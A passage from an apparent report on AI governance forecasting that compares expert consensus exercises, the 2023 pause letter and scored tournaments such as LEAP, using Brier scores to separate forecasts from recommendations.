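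| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data, but no general duty to be fair |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes, plus documentation of energy use for general-purpose models |
| Accountability | Record-keeping, quality management and fines |

A reader could therefore score the group seven out of seven for appearing in the law, lower for binding duties, and lower still for duties in force, because the Digital Omnibus has delayed most of the rules for high-risk systems until more than eight years after the guidelines. Some of the overlap would have happened without the group, because European product safety and data protection law already contained similar ideas.

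The group removed some advice before it reached any lawmaker. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the group, complained in 2019 that his colleagues had dropped the "red lines" he had helped to draft, uses of AI that nobody should allow. His examples included lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. The AI Act later banned harmful social scoring but left out military AI altogether. A reader of only the agreed text would have underestimated how far the law would go on social scoring.

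### The pause letter

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

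No leading lab announced a pause, and no government imposed one. In May Google said it was training Gemini, which it launched in December with test results that it presented as better than GPT-4's. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. A lab may do what a letter asks for unrelated reasons, so anyone scoring adoption has to ask why the lab acted.

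The letter also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, outside audits, ways to mark AI-generated content, and public money for safety research. Governments did more to meet these requests. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and the AI Act requires some marking of AI-generated content. Others had been asking for the same things, so the letter deserves at most a small part of the credit.

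Neither the letter nor the one-sentence statement on extinction that followed in May required signatories to make a forecast, so someone could sign the letter to support a pause while expecting the labs to ignore it.

### Statements that change what they describe

Published statements can affect events, which makes both kinds of record harder to interpret. A self-fulfilling statement helps bring about what it describes, and a self-defeating one helps prevent it. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because customers hear a rumour that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money.

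Organisers of technology forecasts often want their forecasts to influence what happens. Helmer's *Prospects of Technological Progress* (1967) discusses the part forecasting plays in shaping society's future, and offers forecasts for 2000 mainly as illustrations. Japan's surveys may have had some such influence, since the government behind them also funds research. Yokoo found that topics experts rated as less important generally came true less often. Funders may have neglected these topics because of the ratings, or experts may have recognised which topics had little demand. The realisation rates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

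A warning can prevent the harm it predicts. The scientists who met at Asilomar feared what might happen if laboratories took no precautions. Laboratories took precautions and nothing terrible happened, but this does not make the warning a false alarm, because it was about what might happen without them. The years after the NIH relaxed its rules come close to testing that forecast, and they suggest that the danger was smaller than the scientists feared.

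The 272-expert panel's estimates of catastrophe could defeat themselves in the same way, if governments read them and act.

The result of the pause letter could depend on what each lab expected the others to do. Suppose that each of five labs will pause only if it expects at least three of the other four to do so. They will all pause if they all expect a pause, and none will if they all expect none. A published forecast could therefore come true whether it predicted a pause or not, provided that the labs believed it. In 2023 each lab had good reason to expect its rivals to continue. Berg and his colleagues wrote to a much smaller field, in which many scientists knew one another, published their methods and depended on a few public funders, so a scientist who held back could reasonably expect others to do the same.

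### Why some advice was adopted

The three cases differ in who gave the advice, who had power over the people it concerned, and what it cost to follow.

| | Asilomar, 1975 | EU expert group, 2019 | Pause letter, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the advice | Mostly scientists who would have to follow it | 52 people whom the Commission had chosen | More than 30,000 signatories, without the heads of the leading labs |
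| Who could enforce it | The NIH, through its grants | The EU, through law that the Commission proposes | Governments, none of which had asked for the letter |
| Cost of following it | Safer laboratories and some delay | Compliance costs, several years later | Six months of lost progress in a commercial race |
| Result | Guidelines within sixteen months | Uneven adoption in a law of 2024 | No pause |

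Three hand-picked cases cannot show which factor mattered most, especially as all three factors favoured Asilomar and counted against the pause. Comparisons within each case are more informative because they hold some of the factors constant.

The same people signed all of the pause letter's requests, yet the less demanding ones made more progress than the pause. This suggests that how much a request demands matters even when the support is identical. The European group likewise sent all seven of its requirements to the same institution. Those that fitted existing product safety law, such as robustness and record-keeping, became firm duties, while environmental well-being was mostly left to voluntary codes.

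Asilomar shows the importance of control over money. The NIH could enforce its guidelines on the laboratories it funded, but not on private companies that took no federal grants. Members of Congress proposed bills to cover the companies, but none passed. Most companies said they would follow the guidelines anyway, which was easier to promise because the rules were being relaxed by the time industry began large-scale production.

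The number of signatures seems to have mattered least. Berg's letter had eleven and the pause letter had tens of thousands. In March 2023, a forecaster predicting whether labs would pause would have learned more from whether any lab's chief executive had signed, whether any government was drafting a moratorium, and how much a lab would lose by stopping alone.

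## Scored forecasts about AI and its regulation

The assessors who checked Japan's surveys could call a vague topic "partly realised". Organisers of forecasting tournaments have less discretion, because they decide in advance what will count as a yes and score every answer with the same formula. Since 2022, tournaments have produced a fair amount of evidence on how well people forecast what AI can do, but very little on how well they forecast what governments will do about it.

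### Resolution criteria and the Brier score

A resolution criterion needs a deadline and an event that an outsider can check, and it helps if the organisers also rule on awkward cases. For example, the answer to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* is yes only if such controls explicitly target the development of frontier AI models, meaning the most advanced ones, and take effect between 4 November 2025 and 31 July 2026.

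The most common formula is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. (Some tournaments add the squared gap for the "no" answer as well, which doubles every score.)

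| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 24.6% | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome penalises confident mistakes much more than hesitant ones. Someone who gave a 9.7 per cent chance to an event that happened scores more than three times as badly as someone who gave it 50 per cent. Answering 50 per cent to every question always earns 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above that would have scored better by doing so.

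The formula also rewards honesty. If the campaigner thinks a licensing law has a 30 per cent chance of passing and writes 30, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she writes 40 to encourage ministers, it is 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.22, which is worse. Shading a forecast by an amount d adds d² to the expected score, so forecasters do best by writing what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Such a rule can't stop a campaigner from sincerely believing an inflated figure, but her scores will suffer over many questions, and other people will be able to see that.

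Scores are only comparable when forecasters answer the same questions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average of 0.146 for a tournament on AI research that ran from December 2018 to December 2019 on Metaculus, a site where anyone can register forecasts. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives the same figure for the pooled forecasts of superforecasters on other subjects, against 0.195 for ordinary forecasters. The Metaculus forecasters were not necessarily as good as the superforecasters, because their questions may have been easier. On questions about legislation, a forecaster can score well without knowing anything about the bills. If one bill in ten passes, a person who forecasts 10 per cent for every bill will average (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) ÷ 10 = 0.09.

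### The tournament of 2022

The fullest scored record on AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in separate groups of specialists and superforecasters. The organisers then merged the groups for a second debate and another round of forecasts. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. For questions about 2100, they rewarded people for predicting one another's answers.

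Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, in four months of argument, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. The specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent and the superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent, according to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Nobody can score those forecasts this century, so the organisers hoped that short-term questions would give some idea of whom to believe.

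By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved. Its last two columns give each group's Brier scores, treating each result as a yes-or-no event.

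| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists | Superforecasters' score | Specialists' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Level reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Level reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
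| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Both groups would have scored better by writing 50 per cent in every row. But these are not four independent tests. All four depended on the rapid improvement of large language models, so a forecaster who missed it was bound to do badly on the whole table. Other forecasters had already made the same mistake. *AI forecasting two years in*, a 2023 review of benchmark forecasts, reports that in an earlier round the true results were at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible.

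The specialists forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters but only tied with them overall. One reason may be that they expected technology to advance quickly everywhere, which helped their forecasts about AI but hurt those about climate technology. The median specialist thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

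Two crude rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to suggest a small advantage over the no-change rule but not over the trend rule. Someone in government who wants a forecast should therefore prefer a panel's median to any single adviser and compare it with an extension of the current trend.

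Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their long-term forecasts, so it did not show the organisers whose forecasts about extinction to believe. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and specialists 9 per cent.

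### LEAP's design and its early results

The institute started LEAP, the panel that also forecast a major AI harm event, in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer a new set of questions about once a month. The team looked for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited AI researchers, economists, staff at AI companies, and researchers at policy organisations. Of the 881 policy specialists in the sampling pool, 96 completed at least one survey, but only 57 of the 1,640 people from industry did. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the people they had set out to reach, and the headline results did not change. Reweighting can't correct the results, though, if the people who didn't reply think differently from colleagues who did.

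Every panellist sees the resolution criterion and some background figures before answering. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Panellists' pay depends partly on their accuracy under a proper scoring rule. Murphy and colleagues chose this method because people filling in surveys may express their preferences instead of their beliefs, a problem that earlier Delphi researchers struggled to measure. The incentive is probably strongest for questions that resolve soon, since few people will change an answer for a payment in 2040. Despite careful wording, so many respondents misunderstood a question about AI use in school lessons that Murphy and colleagues dropped it.

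LEAP's forecasts of AI capabilities have so far been too low, as those of 2022 were. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, by 2030. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score was already 94 per cent in September 2026. Todd, who is on the panel and scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's, found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would have an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR, the research group whose benchmark the question used, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, as the Forecasting Research Institute later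 reported. Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Most panellists expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and no large effect has appeared.

A forecast can also score well but be poor on timing. The median expert in 2025 gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If the solution holds, the forecast scores a respectable 0.16, but a planner who relied on it would have been badly unprepared for a solution some fourteen years before the deadline.

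### The question about first releases

In LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts and superforecasters forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that this would happen by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave a 50 per cent chance by 2030.

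The Forecasting Research Institute published some of the panellists' reasons. Those who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They thought the most plausible first case would be the European Commission using the powers it gained in August 2026. Those who expected a later date argued that companies' own restraint would make state action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it.

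Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the models in the export-control case described earlier, on Tuesday 9 June (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). The survey closed the next day. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access by any foreign national, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but took both models offline (ABC News 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*), so American customers lost access too. The administration lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

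LEAP's question did not resolve. The institute ruled that the order came three days after the models' release and so could not have restricted it.

The ruling was correct, though many readers will find it pedantic, because a government had just forced two of the world's most capable AI models off the market for security reasons and the forecast of whether governments would restrict such models remained open. The question's precision meant that everyone who answered was forecasting the same event, and nobody can now redefine it to suit their own answer. If the question had been whether governments would "take serious action on dangerous models", some panellists would be claiming success and others would be replying that an eighteen-day suspension was not serious.

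The narrow wording also matches a distinction panellists drew themselves. The sceptics said that governments tend to act on products already in use, as the US government did with its order in June. Under a looser question, the order would have counted in favour of those who expected early restrictions, although it fits the sceptics' reasoning at least as well.

Rescoring the forecast on a broader reading would not help either. An expert who gave a 10 per cent chance to a restriction on first releases in 2026 would score 0.81 if the June order counted, but the same expert might have said 30 per cent if the institute had asked about restrictions of any kind.

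This precision makes the question less useful to a minister who wants to know whether governments will intervene when a model looks dangerous, because restricting first release is only one way to do so. Other forecasting questions define intervention differently. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has a very small market called *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*. It covers models already on sale as well as those still in testing, and it counts any legal order that reduces the number of people who can use a model compared with its previous or planned availability. In October 2025, the crowd on Metaculus gave a 10 per cent chance that the US government would have formal veto power over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. The June order does not fit neatly into any of these three questions or the RAND question about export controls.

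| Question | Forecast | Does the June order count? |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP: the US, UK or EU restricts a model's first public release on safety grounds | 50% by 2030 | No, because the models were already public |
| Manifold: a government requires OpenAI or xAI to restrict access to a model before 2027 | 40% | No, because the order was to Anthropic, though it would probably count if the market covered that company |
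| RAND: new export controls explicitly target frontier AI development by 31 July 2026 | Not compared here | Arguable, because the order concerned the use of finished models |
| Metaculus: the US has formal veto power over deployment before 2028 | 10% | Arguable, because the government stopped a deployment without any law that gives it a general veto |

As worded, LEAP's question could also miss government action during model development. In October 2026, MacCarthy and Beier argued in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the summer's worst incidents happened while companies were developing and testing unreleased models, and that governments should regulate that work directly. A law that did so would be one of the most important events in AI governance, but it might not affect first releases.

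A sensible remedy is to ask several narrow questions and publish them together. Organisers could ask separately about restrictions on development, on first release and on models already in use, and then ask whether any of the three will happen. Each answer could be scored, and the minister could read the one that matters to her.

### Forecasts of AI law that have come due

Few forecasts of AI regulation have reached their deadlines. The most varied set comes from a two-day workshop that Metaculus held with the Future of Life Institute in the spring of 2023, soon after the pause letter. About twenty professional forecasters and subject specialists took part, though on average only five or six answered each question. They concluded that meaningful US policy action on AI was unlikely before 2027. The report defined "meaningful" as reducing existential risk by a non-trivial amount. Nobody can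 observe such a reduction, so the main conclusion can't be scored, but the more specific forecasts behind it can be, with some difficulty.

| Workshop forecast, 2023 | Median | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US requires developers to report large training runs, by 2026 | 15% | President Biden ordered it in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 | 0.72 or 0.02 |
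| US limits the computing power that developers may use, by 2027 | 15% | No limit by early December 2026 | 0.02 if that holds |
| US restricts AI systems from calling their own programming interfaces, by 2027 | 7% | No such rule by early December 2026 | Below 0.01 if that holds |
| Open-source developers match GPT-4, by 2027 | 45% | Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek released open models of about that standard in 2024 | 0.30 |

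The score in the first row depends on whether a revoked order counts. Biden's executive order, issued about half a year after the workshop, told the Commerce Department to require reports on the largest training runs, but it was revoked before the deadline. If a requirement at any time before the deadline counts, the participants were badly wrong and score 0.72, but if it had to be in force on the deadline, they were right and score 0.02. The published summary of the forecast does not cover this case, and participants probably did not have it in mind.

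The workshop's low probabilities for new federal restrictions look good at face value. The no-change rule would have scored slightly better on those two rows, because it would have given the restrictions no chance. The forecasts were useful mainly to people who expected the pause letter to lead to quick legislation.

Workshop participants also gave an 80 per cent chance to a "moderate AI catastrophe" by 2030. The term meant a disaster, or a series of disasters within 30 days, that led a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. That is a good resolution criterion, but a newspaper that printed "80 per cent chance of AI catastrophe" would mislead readers about what was forecast.

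The best-documented European case concerns the AI Act. On 10 October 2023, Metaculus users RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) opened the question *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*, about whether the Act would cover the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. It drew forecasts from 92 people and resolved as yes on 12 July 2024, the day the EU published the Act. Metaculus reports that the community "gave this a 99% chance".

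That figure is the crowd's last forecast, and it shows little foresight. The outcome was in doubt when the question opened, and in November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models. Negotiators settled the matter in December, so by the following summer anyone who read the news could have forecast 99 per cent. Metaculus also scores forecasts as they stood on 13 October 2023, three days after the question opened, and those scores are the ones worth comparing. A user who forecast 60 per cent in October and 99 per cent in July would score 0.16 on the first date and 0.0001 on the second, although only the October forecast could have helped a company to prepare.

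The same caution applies to predictions that nothing will happen. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes one about whether the US federal government would enact legislation that substantively regulates AI before 1 January 2026. One forecaster gave it 5 per cent in June 2025 and had not changed that answer by December, when the consensus was 1 per cent and 26 days remained. Congress passed no general AI law that year. The squared error was 0.0025 for the June forecast and 0.0001 for the December consensus, but the June forecast had to cover almost seven months in which a law could have passed.

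Most other forecasts about AI regulation cannot be scored for years. In October 2025 the Metaculus crowd gave a 25 per cent chance that the United States would require safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029. The expectations that Brandt and Segal collected for the Council on Foreign Relations are about 2035. The 38 questions that have resolved from the 2022 tournament cover topics from bioweapons to AI benchmarks, but none is about AI law.

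### Tetlock's political experts and the problem of small numbers

The largest earlier record of this kind covers politics in general. Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist who later worked on both the 2022 tournament and LEAP, began asking political experts for probabilities in the 1980s. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported on more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. The questions included whether a governing party would keep its majority and whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same.

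The experts in Tetlock's study did only slightly better than someone who gave every option an equal chance, and on some measures they did worse. Simple rules that extended recent trends were more accurate than the experts. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-informed people from outside it. Events that the experts had called impossible or nearly so happened about 15 per cent of the time. Forecasting 15 per cent for all of these events, instead of 0, would have cut the average Brier score from 0.15 to 0.13. People who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions did better than those who applied one big theory to everything, especially on long-range forecasts.

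Tetlock and his colleagues later found the superforecasters in a tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored in the early 2010s, which showed that skill at political forecasting exists and lasts from year to year. But the 2005 study is still the best available guide to what happens when organisers ask prominent experts about politics without selecting them for accuracy, as most panels on AI governance do.

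A few resolved questions can't show whether those panels do any better. Suppose an expert gives ten proposed AI laws a 70 per cent chance each, and five pass. If her forecasts were perfectly calibrated, five or fewer would pass about 15 per cent of the time, so she may have been unlucky. If she gave the same probability to 100 laws and 50 passed, the chance of a result that low would be less than one in ten thousand, and bad luck would be an implausible explanation. Both calculations assume that the laws pass or fail independently. Ten bills before the same Congress and president are closer to two or three independent tests than to ten.

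There is little evidence that forecasters' records on AI capabilities, where many more questions have resolved, show how well they would forecast AI regulation. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) cites research suggesting that superforecasting skill in one field does not necessarily transfer to another, and that experts are often poor forecasters even in their own subject. The 2022 results also suggest that skill may not transfer, since the group that did better on AI benchmarks did worse on hydrogen and carbon capture.

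Superforecasters may be better than AI specialists at forecasting regulation, even if their scores on AI benchmark questions don't show it. They earned the title by forecasting elections, conflicts and government decisions, and a vote on an AI treaty is more like those than like a mathematics test. AI specialists know the technology better but have no comparable record of forecasting what parliaments do.

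Forecasts about AI and forecasts about its regulation are linked, because governments respond to what AI can do. A person who expected slow progress in 2023 had less reason to expect new laws. The Metaculus workshop underestimated open models, and it gave only a 15 per cent chance to a reporting requirement that a president ordered within months. Two errors can't establish this link, but the LEAP panellists who expected an early restriction on releases also based their forecasts on how governments would react to a model's abilities. If the panel as a whole is still underestimating AI, its median date of 2030 for such a restriction may be too late.

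LEAP could eventually test this, since the same people answer both kinds of question and the institute keeps every answer. It would need several dozen regulation questions that resolve within a year or two. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that forecasting of artificial general intelligence lacks resolved forecasts for calibration, and they recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones. Such milestones are easy to find in governance. Forecasters could predict whether the European Commission will fine a model developer by the end of 2027, whether Illinois will start its compulsory audits on time in 2028, or whether a fifth state will ratify the Council of Europe's convention next year.

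## How to tell a forecast from a recommendation in a published exercise

Forecasting tournaments publish the exact question, its deadline and the rule for settling it. Most expert consensus exercises on AI governance reach the public as a percentage under a headline, so readers have to work out what the experts claimed. Seven checks will usually show whether it was a forecast or a recommendation.

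1. Read the question as the panel saw it, not the headline. Headline writers drop deadlines and conditions and change verbs, so only the questionnaire shows what people answered.
2. Ask what event, by what date, would show the answer to be wrong. If no event could, the answer is either a recommendation or a forecast too vague to score.
3. Ask whether the expert would answer differently on learning that nobody would act. An expert who thinks companies should commission outside audits can go on thinking so even if no company ever will, but one who predicted that they would has to withdraw the prediction. Judgements about what audits would achieve also survive this news, so the check identifies only forecasts of adoption.
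4. Look for an assumed scenario, such as "business as usual". A probability that holds only under a condition says nothing about how likely the condition is.
5. See whether the organisers asked about desirability and probability separately. If they asked only one question, some respondents may have used it to answer the other.
6. Read the written rationales and separate reasons of fact ("companies will not pay for this") from reasons of value ("people have a right to know"). They show which question respondents thought they were answering.
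7. Find the sentence where the authors move from ratings to advice. Everything after it is the authors' own argument and needs its own evidence. In the 272-expert Delphi, Saeri and colleagues make the move in their conclusion, where they write that "expert consensus also points toward actionable paths forward".

### The Pew and Elon canvassing

In the summer of 2020, Pew Research Center, which takes no policy positions, and Elon University asked technology experts about the future of ethical AI. *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (Rainie, Anderson and Vogels, 2021) reported that 68 per cent gave a pessimistic answer. The news site VentureBeat headlined its version *Ethical AI will not see broad adoption by 2030, study suggests*, which omits the experts and their doubt and is close to a flat prediction.

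*About this canvassing of experts* (Pew Research Center, 2021) shows that the exercise asked for forecasts. Its introduction told respondents that the questions "seek your predictions". Respondents had to answer yes or no to whether, by 2030, most AI systems in use by organisations of all sorts would "employ ethical principles focused primarily on the public good". Yes was chosen by 32 per cent and no by 68 per cent. The organisers emailed more than 10,000 people, who could pass the link on, and received 602 replies, a response rate of about 6 per cent at most. Pew calls the sample non-scientific, and the percentages describe only the people who answered.

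The question set a higher bar than either headline suggests. A bank's lending software could pass every test of fairness and still exist primarily to make money, so an expert who expected fair lending software everywhere could have answered no. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme, said one of her reasons was that many organisations focus on other goals. Robert Atkinson, who heads a technology think tank, thought the real question was whether most AI works as society expects, and his answer to that was "almost 100% 'yes.'"

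The question has a date but no resolution criterion. An assessor in 2030 could answer yes by counting every company that has published AI principles, or no by counting only systems built mainly for the public good. Jeff Johnson, a computer scientist, also asked which systems to include. He expected most new applications to be hidden from public view, for military or criminal purposes, and thought that counting them would make the answer no "without a doubt".

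It was still a forecasting question, because an expert who learned that no company or government would act on ethical principles would have had to answer no, whatever she hoped would happen.

The question did not specify a scenario, so respondents supplied their own. Henning Schulzrinne, a former chief technology officer of the US communications regulator, wrote that the answer depended strongly on the government in place over the next few years. James Morris, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, wrote "Ask me after November", when the United States would elect a president. Suppose an expert thought the election a toss-up, and put the chance that the answer would be yes at 60 per cent under one winner and 20 per cent under the other. Her overall probability would be 40 per cent, so she should answer no. A colleague with identical views who considered only the first winner would answer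 yes.

The organisers did not ask how much respondents wanted the outcome. When they requested a written explanation, they asked several questions at once, including whether AI would mostly be used ethically, what gave respondents the most hope and what worried them the most. Unsurprisingly, the replies contain several kinds of claim.

| Respondent | Claim | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Irina Raicu | Most AI systems will take more than ten years to meet the description | Forecast |
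| J. Nathan Matias, a Cornell professor | By 2030 the industry will have adopted ethical guidelines and compliance checks, which will calm critics without settling conflicts of values | Forecast |
| An unnamed architect at a technology company | The EU's AI legislation will be in place "within three years" | Forecast |
| Mike Godwin, a lawyer | Some public abuse of AI will probably lead to blunt bans or a patchwork of limits | Forecast without a date |
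| Jon Lebkowsky, a digital strategist | He is "stating an aspiration", not predicting ethical AI | Wish |
| Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist | "I choose to believe that things will work out well" | Wish |
| Alan Mutter, a former Silicon Valley chief executive | "We need a better moral barometer than the NASDAQ index" | Wish, phrased as advice |
| Alexandra Samuel, a technology writer | Without enforceable international agreements there will be "an almost inevitable race to the bottom" | Warning |

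A warning such as Samuel's is a conditional forecast that implies a recommendation. She does not say how likely governments are to reach such agreements, so quoting her as predicting the race to the bottom outright would misrepresent her.

Some answers shift from hope to forecast partway through. Gary Bolles, of Singularity University, began with "I hope" but moved into the future tense, writing for example that "massive energy will be focused on new technologies" that detect breaches of ethical guidelines. Quoted alone, this would pass for a confident forecast, but he then warned that none of it might happen unless financial incentives changed. Fred Baker, an internet engineer, separated his hope from his forecast, writing that he would like AI to be far more ethical but did not think its ethics would ultimately change.

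At least one yes vote also expressed a hope and was not a plain forecast. Morris wrote "I had to say 'yes'", then called the outcome he hoped for "a longshot". Andrew Koch, who runs an education institute, would have ticked "Yes, but" if he could. Nobody can tell how many others were in the same position, and the table doesn't show it because it includes only a small selection of the published answers.

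The architect's forecast was right about the law but about a year early. Its three years, counted from July 2020, ended in July 2023, and the EU published the AI Act in July 2024. Godwin's forecast fits the EU's recent ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, but a prediction that some abuse will eventually lead to some limits was almost certain to come true.

On the last check, for a move to advice, Rainie and colleagues do not turn the 68 per cent into a recommendation. But their summary of the hopeful answers states that "the unstoppable rollout of new AI is inevitable" in the same voice as the findings. Only the label "Hopes" shows that this is what some respondents thought, so a careless reader could quote it as Pew's own forecast.

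### Where the checks fail

One way to tell whether an answer is a forecast is to ask whether the expert would still give it after learning that nobody will act. This test assumes that the expert is not the one who would act. When people with power describe the future, their statements can be forecasts, promises or both. In January 2012, for example, the committee that sets US interest rates said it expected to keep them exceptionally low until at least late 2014. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two readings of such statements. In "Delphic" guidance, named after the oracle and not RAND's Delphi method, the committee forecasts the economy and its own likely response. In "Odyssean" guidance, it commits itself, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast.

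On the Delphic reading, the committee would keep rates low because it expected a weak economy, and would raise them if the economy recovered early. On the Odyssean reading, it would keep them low even then. A business owner deciding whether to borrow would worry about weak demand from her customers if she took the Delphic reading, but would be encouraged by the prospect of low interest on her loan if she took the Odyssean one.

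Campbell and colleagues studied how audiences interpreted earlier statements. When a statement led markets to expect higher interest rates, professional forecasters tended to lower their unemployment forecasts. In standard models, a surprise tightening raises unemployment, so the forecasters were apparently treating the statements partly as news about the economy. The test relied on years of market data, and nothing comparable exists for statements about AI governance.

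Suppose the head of an AI company tells a survey that her company will commission an outside audit of every major model by 2028. A better question than what she would say if nobody acted, which makes no sense because she decides, is what she would do if a rival released a model without an audit. Her statement was a forecast if she would then drop her own audit, and something closer to a commitment if she would face a penalty for dropping it.

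The word "feasible" causes a different problem, because it can mean either possible or acceptable to others. In Linstone and Turoff's handbook, a measure is "definitely feasible" only if the public would accept it, whereas the 2020 Delphi on AI ethics asked whether a measure was possible in theory. A minister who calls a licensing law unfeasible may be making a technical judgement that inspectors lack the tools, or she may mean that voters would object or that she does not want to put political effort into it. Readers can check which meaning applies by asking whether the obstacle would disappear if somebody changed their mind, in which case "feasible" means "acceptable".

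Turoff thought a Delphi could estimate the consequences and acceptability of a policy only if its design let the organiser distinguish disagreement caused by missing information from disagreement caused by conflicting interests.

No check can separate forecasts from recommendations in an index that mixes them if its parts are unpublished, as with the responsibility scores in the 272-expert Delphi. Readers should not quote such a score as either.

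### What organisers can do

Organisers can prevent most of these problems when they write the questionnaire. The simplest change is to ask separately what people want and what they expect, as the European Policy Delphi did. *A New Age of Enlightenment?* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) describes a step in this direction, Elon University's canvassing of about 250 experts in late 2023. Of the respondents, 45 per cent thought it likely that scientists would agree by 2040 that artificial general intelligence had been achieved. In answer to a separate question about the advances they expected, 37 per cent were more concerned than excited and 16 per cent more excited than concerned. Separate questions keep the forecast distinct from the attitudes, but the published totals don't show whether the worried respondents were also the ones who thought the achievement likely, so organisers should cross-tabulate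 the answers.

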